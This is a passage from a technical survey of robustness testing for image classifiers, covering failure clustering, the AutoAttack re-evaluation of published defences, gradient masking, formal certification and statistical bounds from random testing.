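An average can hide such damage when some transformations produce far more failures than others. Suppose 900 failures come from brightness changes and 100 from rotations, both with a loss of 2.0. If retraining lowers the brightness loss to 0.5 but raises the rotation loss to 4.0, the overall average falls from 2.0 to 0.85 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.0), so the repair looks successful even though the rotation loss has doubled. In the experiment, too, the transformations whose loss rose had produced fewer failures than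 the others.

Repairing one weakness can worsen another because both depend on the same decision boundary. Moving the boundary away from darkened images of one class can bring it closer to rotated images of another. The researchers found that when the loss for one transformation fell, the loss for about half of the others rose. This is weak evidence that such conflicts are common, since about half would also rise if the other losses drifted at random.

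A higher loss doesn't always mean more failures. If the probability of the correct label drops from 95% to 70%, the loss rises but the answer stays the same. The researchers therefore also applied each transformation at random and measured how often the network's answer changed. The table gives this failure rate for the most harmful transformation.

| Network | Before retraining | After standard retraining | After retraining with equal weights |
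|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 76.0% | 98.5% | 67.5% |
| VGG | 78.5% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| Inception | 85.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| MobileNet | 72.5% | 99.0% | 61.0% |
| DenseNet | 91.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| FaceNet | 88.0% | 97.0% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet | 68.0% | 85.0% | 30.0% |
| EfficientNet | 90.0% | 100% | 62.5% |

Standard retraining raised the worst failure rate in seven of the eight networks. In each of those seven, at least one transformation must have become more harmful, because none had previously reached the new maximum. The table doesn't show how many became more harmful, so the loss is still the only evidence for the 30% figure.

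The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which averages the loss for each transformation and adds up the averages. In the example above, the total would rise from 4.0 to 4.5, so training would not favour that change. The worst failure rate fell in all eight networks, and their accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. But the measurements cover only transformations from the original lists, so they don't show whether the networks became more robust to other changes.

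### Limits of the list

The number of erroneous properties can't rank these networks. Every transformation on the list can fool the networks it applies to, so the count always reaches 1,988 if the search runs long enough. The total also depends on how finely the tester divides the list. Splitting rotation into clockwise and anticlockwise turns one error into two in the same network.

The proposal is hard to apply to the adversarial pairs in the earlier experiments because DeepConcolic and similar tools don't choose from a list of transformations. If the list had a single entry for "small changes to pixel values", all the failures in suites A and B would count as one erroneous property. Transformations also don't correspond one-to-one with misclassified regions. Rotation might push 6s and 7s into separate regions and still count once, while brightness changes and blurring might push images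 into the same region and count twice.

Counting failures by kind also gives rare and frequent failures equal weight. Before retraining, ResNet's most harmful transformation changed its answer in 76% of attempts and the least harmful in 1.5%, yet each adds one to the total. A tester who knows how often each transformation occurs in practice could weight it by that frequency multiplied by its failure rate. The raw count of failures doesn't do this either, because it weights each kind by how often the search produced it.

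*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already argued the opposite, that testers should aim directly for misclassifications instead of variety. It found that measures of variety were particularly poor at identifying failures caused by small changes. That is a good reason to use a directed search to show that a network isn't robust at particular seeds, but it doesn't help a developer work out whether 900 failures are one problem or many.

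### Sorting failures into clusters

Testers can also sort failures into kinds afterwards, without a list of transformations. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, did this for misclassified ordinary images. They used a network trained on photographs to extract 512 features from each image, and added the image's correct and predicted labels. They compressed this data, clustered nearby images and treated each cluster as one fault.

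For an MNIST network, 9,270 misclassified images formed 85 clusters. For a CIFAR-10 network, 2,880 misclassified images formed 187 clusters, so the network with fewer failures had more than twice as many kinds of failure. The method discards isolated images as noise, so it can miss a rare kind of failure that the erroneous-property count would include.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart to suites A and B. It compares 15 ways of selecting images for people to label. One method, DSA, picks images that trigger unusual activations. It was in the leading group by number of failures in 21 of 22 classification settings, but by number of clusters of failures in only 12. One setting used MNIST images, half of them adversarial, and suites of 125 images on average. All the images DSA picked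 were failures, but they fell into only 6.75 clusters on average. Random selection found about 61 failures in 11.25 clusters.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a cluster has a single cause by retraining networks on 85% of one cluster at a time. On MNIST, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on the other clusters. The gap suggests that the clusters have different causes. The gain on other clusters doesn't contradict the finding that repairs can do harm, because the network had already misclassified all of these images, so its accuracy on them could not fall.

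Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call failure rates "highly misleading" for comparing how many faults different selection methods find, and count clusters instead. They also use CLIP to match images with words that describe them, then estimate how likely the network is to fail when each concept is present. This gives developers a description of what goes wrong, which Yuan and colleagues' generated transformations do not provide.

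Clustering by visual features may work less well for adversarial pairs. A barely visible perturbation leaves most of these features unchanged, so the clusters could mainly reflect which seeds the tests came from. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by counting the different combinations of correct and wrongly predicted labels, such as a 7 classified as a 1. Ten classes give 90 possible combinations. A tester could apply this measure to adversarial pairs by using the seed's label as the correct one, although two unrelated ways of mistaking a 7 for a 1 would count as the same kind of failure.

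*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) takes failures that share a seed and a wrong output and clusters them by how similar the network's activations are. Raising the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 increased one tool's cluster count from 5,910 to 6,590 but didn't change the order of the seven tools compared. Suite A would have at least 30 clusters despite its single region, because this method never merges failures from different seeds.

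*TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) divides all the available images, including those the network classifies correctly, into regions. It tries many ways of clustering the images and keeps the one whose regions a separate network can best tell apart. In a test with deliberately inserted faults, choosing 9% of the inputs by region exposed a fault every time, while choosing the same number at random did so 65% of the time.

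The map depends on the clustering methods they tried but not on the network under test, so a tester can use one map to compare two networks' failure rates region by region. Testers can also place new tests on the same map to see whether a generator has stayed in one region, a risk that De Vita and colleagues see in existing tools.

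## Published defences re-tested with AutoAttack

A tester can only sort the failures that a search has found. A search may find few because the classifier is robust or because the search was weak, and the tester can't tell which from the count alone. In 2020, two researchers used AutoAttack to re-test dozens of classifiers whose developers had published robustness figures. Nearly all the figures were too high, some by more than 30 percentage points, because the original searches had missed adversarial examples.

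Local robustness at an image is a claim about every image within ε, so a single adversarial pair disproves it if both images have the same true label, but failing to find one does not prove it. The distance between the two images is an upper bound on the smallest distance at which the network can fail there, though this bound can be very loose. For example, a tester who had tried only sign-sign coverage on DeepConcolic's MNIST network would have overestimated its smallest adversarial L∞ distance at least thirtyfold, because neuron coverage led to a much closer failure.

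A search that finds no pair has examined only some of the images within ε, but the claim covers all of them. The empty result does not prove the claim unless the tester also has a guarantee about the search, such as a proof that it would have found a pair if one existed.

### Robust accuracy as an upper estimate

Robust accuracy extends local robustness to a test set. For n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

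robust accuracy(ε) = |{i : f(z) = yᵢ for every valid image z with distance(xᵢ, z) ≤ ε}| / n.

The unaltered image is one of the allowed z, so an image that the network already misclassifies never counts as robust. Because nobody can check every z, researchers attack each image and report the share that the network classified correctly both before and after the attack.

That estimate is never too low if the altered images keep their true labels. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 30 of those 90, the estimate is 60%. A better attack could lower it, possibly to zero, but couldn't raise it. Altered images that have lost their true label bias the estimate downward, which is why Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate rose by almost six points when they excluded invalid images.

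### The four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many inflated estimates on the way researchers used PGD, the most popular attack. Its success depends on a fixed step size and on the loss it tries to raise. They built AutoAttack, which leaves the user no settings to tune and combines four attacks:

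- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps to explore the permitted region. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if progress has stalled, then continues from the best image so far. It tries to raise the usual training loss, cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the most damaging change within ε.
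- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, so it still works when gradients are useless.

AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of its four attacks succeeds. Targeting specific labels can make an attack stronger. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, APGD-DLR left a robust accuracy of 48.4% when any wrong label counted as success, and 35.9% when it targeted nine labels separately.

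### How far the published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight of those. One MNIST classifier's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the other classifier, the developers had restarted PGD 180 times, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with much less computation.

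They also tested six classifiers that include a random component, three of them at two thresholds. All nine results were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

The table shows five of the 49 defences, from teams led by Madry, Atzmon, Xiao, Chan and Pang. All are CIFAR-10 classifiers, tested at an L∞ threshold of 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. The middle columns give the robust accuracy under each attack alone.

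| Team | Ordinary accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

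The last row shows that the number of adversarial pairs can depend heavily on the attack. Pang's network classified 9,352 of the 10,000 test images correctly. At the same threshold, APGD-CE fooled it on 404 of these, an adversarial rate of 4.3%, while APGD-DLR fooled it on all of them.

No single attack would have been enough. FAB didn't fool Xiao's network on any image. Square Attack, which makes random changes, fooled it on more images than either gradient attack did. The four attacks together fooled it on even more, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

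Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't consider it the strongest possible attack.

### Gradient masking

Many of the largest errors come from gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as a defence having gradients that aren't useful for finding the nearest adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but an attack that relies on the gradient misses them.

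Very large scores are enough to cause this. Suppose a network has only two labels, with a score of 5 for the correct one and 3 for the wrong one. If p is the probability it assigns to the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(1 − p) × (gradient of the wrong score − gradient of the correct score).

Here 1 − p is about 0.12, so the attack has a direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes no image's label, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But 1 − p is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stops moving.

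Atzmon's network had this problem. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, and PGD worked much better once Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. Their DLR loss avoids the problem by using a ratio. For a correctly classified image whose three highest scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, its basic form is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100.

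Masking has other causes too. The defence in the 2024 evaluation chose its preprocessing at random, which made the loss surface jagged and created many points where gradient attacks can get stuck. Turning off the randomness smoothed the surface but didn't remove all of these points. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in fully differentiable networks, where nothing obvious blocks the gradient.

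A simple way to check an attack is to remove the distance limit. With an L∞ threshold of 1, an attack can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one gradient attack left robust accuracy at 16% on a network that reads ballot marks. The attack must have been failing, so its results at smaller thresholds can't be trusted either.

Gradient masking can also affect test generators that follow gradients, such as DeepXplore. It can't explain a low count of adversarial examples from DeepConcolic, whose linear programs don't use the gradient of the loss. But those programs aren't designed to find inputs that change the label, so they may miss adversarial examples even without masking.

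### RobustBench and AutoAttack in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind the RobustBench ranking, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 entries, including 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 with an average robust accuracy of 53.4%. The best of these had 75.28%, compared with 59.53% for the best in Croce and Hein's 2020 table. RobustBench's project page uses that older classifier as its worked example.

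The leading classifier correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy counts those extra errors as failures, but an adversarial rate calculated only on correctly classified seeds leaves them out.

AutoAttack remains much harder to withstand than PGD alone. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In the same comparison, a classifier trained on examples from Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack had 84.89% ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

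Attacks stronger than AutoAttack now exist for many defences. In its survey of the field, *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The attack targets networks in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and misdirects the search. *Auto-ART* also cites 2025 work on defences that use a diffusion model to clean up each image before classifying it. Their apparent robustness collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the random steps often enough. The robustness reported in the ranking is therefore still an upper estimate.

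An attack's results depend on its software implementation as well as its method. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how close its results came, across a range of distances, to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A perfect score would mean only that no other attack in the comparison did better.

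Some shortcuts in running AutoAttack have little effect on the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which raised the estimates by about half a point. The effect may be larger for other networks, since FAB was the strongest single attack on Atzmon's.

AutoAttack is also a poor way to rank classifiers that had no adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it pushed nearly all such networks below 10% accuracy. The ten MNIST networks in Sun and colleagues' study had no adversarial training either, so a strong attack at a large threshold might have reduced them all to near-zero accuracy. Ranking them would require testing at several smaller thresholds or measuring the smallest adversarial distance for each image.

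### A million random pairs

A 2018 Lipschitz experiment by Sun and colleagues shows the same problem without labels. They measured the ratio of output change to image change for one MNIST image. Among a million random pairs, the highest ratio was 3.23 and most were below 2. The directed search found ratios of up to 10.38, with most between 3.5 and 10.

The search, which needs no gradients, holds one image fixed and moves the other within a permitted region to make the outputs differ as much as possible. It then fixes the image it has found, moves the other one, and repeats. In the researchers' comparison on 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, the directed search did much better on both sets.

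Both results are lower bounds on the largest possible ratio, the Lipschitz constant K. An upper bound would be far more useful, because it would give a guarantee. If both distances are L∞, a change of size d moves each score by at most Kd. The gap between the top two scores then shrinks by at most 2Kd, so the label can't change as long as

d < gap / (2K).

With a gap of 2, the safe distance would be 0.31 if K were 3.23 and 0.096 if K were 10.38. Using the value from the random pairs, 3.23, would therefore make the region more than three times too wide. Even 0.096 isn't guaranteed, since a better search might find a ratio above 10.38.

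### Proofs and their limits

Testers can look for three kinds of evidence, which answer different questions.

| Evidence | If it finds a failure | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The network isn't robust at that image | Nothing follows about images the attack didn't try |
| Formal certification | The network isn't robust at that image | A completed proof rules out every failure within ε |
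| Random sampling | The network isn't robust at that image | Failures are probably rare among changes of the kind sampled |

Certification works with ranges of pixel values instead of single images. The neuron in the DeepConcolic example computes u = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2. If each pixel of the image (0.20, 0.50) may move by up to 0.05, then x₁ lies between 0.15 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0.45 and 0.55. The value of u must then lie between −0.45 and −0.15, so we know without sampling that the neuron is off for every allowed image.

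If each pixel may move by 0.2, u can range from −0.9 to 0.3, so the neuron could be on or off, and the program has to treat these as separate cases. It carries the ranges through to the final scores and succeeds if the correct label always has the highest score. Proofs can take so long because many undecided neurons create an enormous number of cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how well current verification programs do. One set of problems came from six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. Before the competition, the designer of this set ran α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the undecided images to the certified ones. If the program's verdicts are right, the true robust accuracy must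 lie between the certified share and this total.

| Dataset and L∞ threshold | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
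| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified score, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. At 8/255, the ranges are narrow, but the networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images. RobustBench's leader has about twice their robust accuracy at that threshold, though its figure comes from attacks and is unproven.

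Large networks are still difficult. The competition included VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of the problems allowed changes to only one pixel. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the designers reduced the models to two or three layers and used a threshold of 1/255. The two models classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The programs can be wrong. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner made one such error while solving 3,164 problems in the main track, and the fourth-place program made 94. A false proof can go unnoticed because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on another entrant to find a counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. According to Talluri, an earlier benchmark of this kind exposed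 bugs in three established programs.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, so a proof can fail to hold for the network on images very close to a boundary. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose outputs met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned points but didn't refute another program's proof.

When proofs and attacks both work well, together they can determine robust accuracy almost exactly. In Croce and Hein's re-test, an MNIST classifier had a robust accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack at a threshold of 0.3, and its developers had proved that the true figure was at least 93.32%. But a proof only guarantees that the label stays the same, and one certified MNIST network still disagreed with people about the right label.

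### What n random tests without a failure imply

Random sampling instead measures what Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call probabilistic robustness in *PRBench*. For an image x with correct label y, this is the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is drawn at random from a chosen distribution. They argue that this is often the more practical measure, since many applications only need the risk to stay below some limit. That is reasonable for sensor noise if the chosen distribution resembles the real noise, but high probabilistic robustness doesn't protect against someone who picks δ deliberately.

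In a comparison of 229 trained models, training on adversarial examples usually improved robustness to both random changes and attacks. Training aimed at random changes gave better ordinary accuracy but less protection against attacks.

A simple formula shows how much a clean run of random tests is worth. Let p be the probability that one random change causes a failure. If n changes are independent, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

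(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the true failure probability after a thousand tests without a failure. If the probability were any higher, a run that long without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

A low bound on the failure rate under random changes is weak evidence about the worst case, as Ma and colleagues' DeepCT experiment shows. For each image that survived their 10,000 random changes, the bound is 0.03% if the changes were independent. Yet about 10% of DeepCT's tests on a sample of those images were adversarial. These results are compatible because the rule limits how common failures are among random changes, not how easily a directed search can find them.

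Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum argument explains the gap. For 784 pixels with weights of size m, positive or negative, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε can change the score by 784εm. If each pixel instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only

εm × √(784/3) ≈ 16εm.

Suppose a rise of 162εm is enough to change the label. The attacker can achieve that with about a fifth of the permitted change per pixel. With random noise, a rise that large is ten standard deviations from the average and happens less than once in 10²¹ tries, so a million random tests would almost certainly find nothing.

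The rule doesn't apply to coverage-guided suites, even as a statement about probability, because it requires independent tests from one fixed distribution. A coverage-guided tool chooses each test based on what earlier tests covered, and often builds it by altering one of them. A thousand near-copies of one image may give little more evidence than a single test, for which the 95% bound is 95%. Near-duplicates are as much of a problem here as in counting failures. It is also unclear what p would refer to, since the tool changes its targets as it runs.

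A tester could still apply the rule to whole runs of such a tool. If the tester draws 300 seeds at random and runs the tool separately on each, the runs are independent even though the tests within them aren't. If no run finds a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of seeds for which this tool would find one is about 1%, though a stronger tool might find one for every seed.
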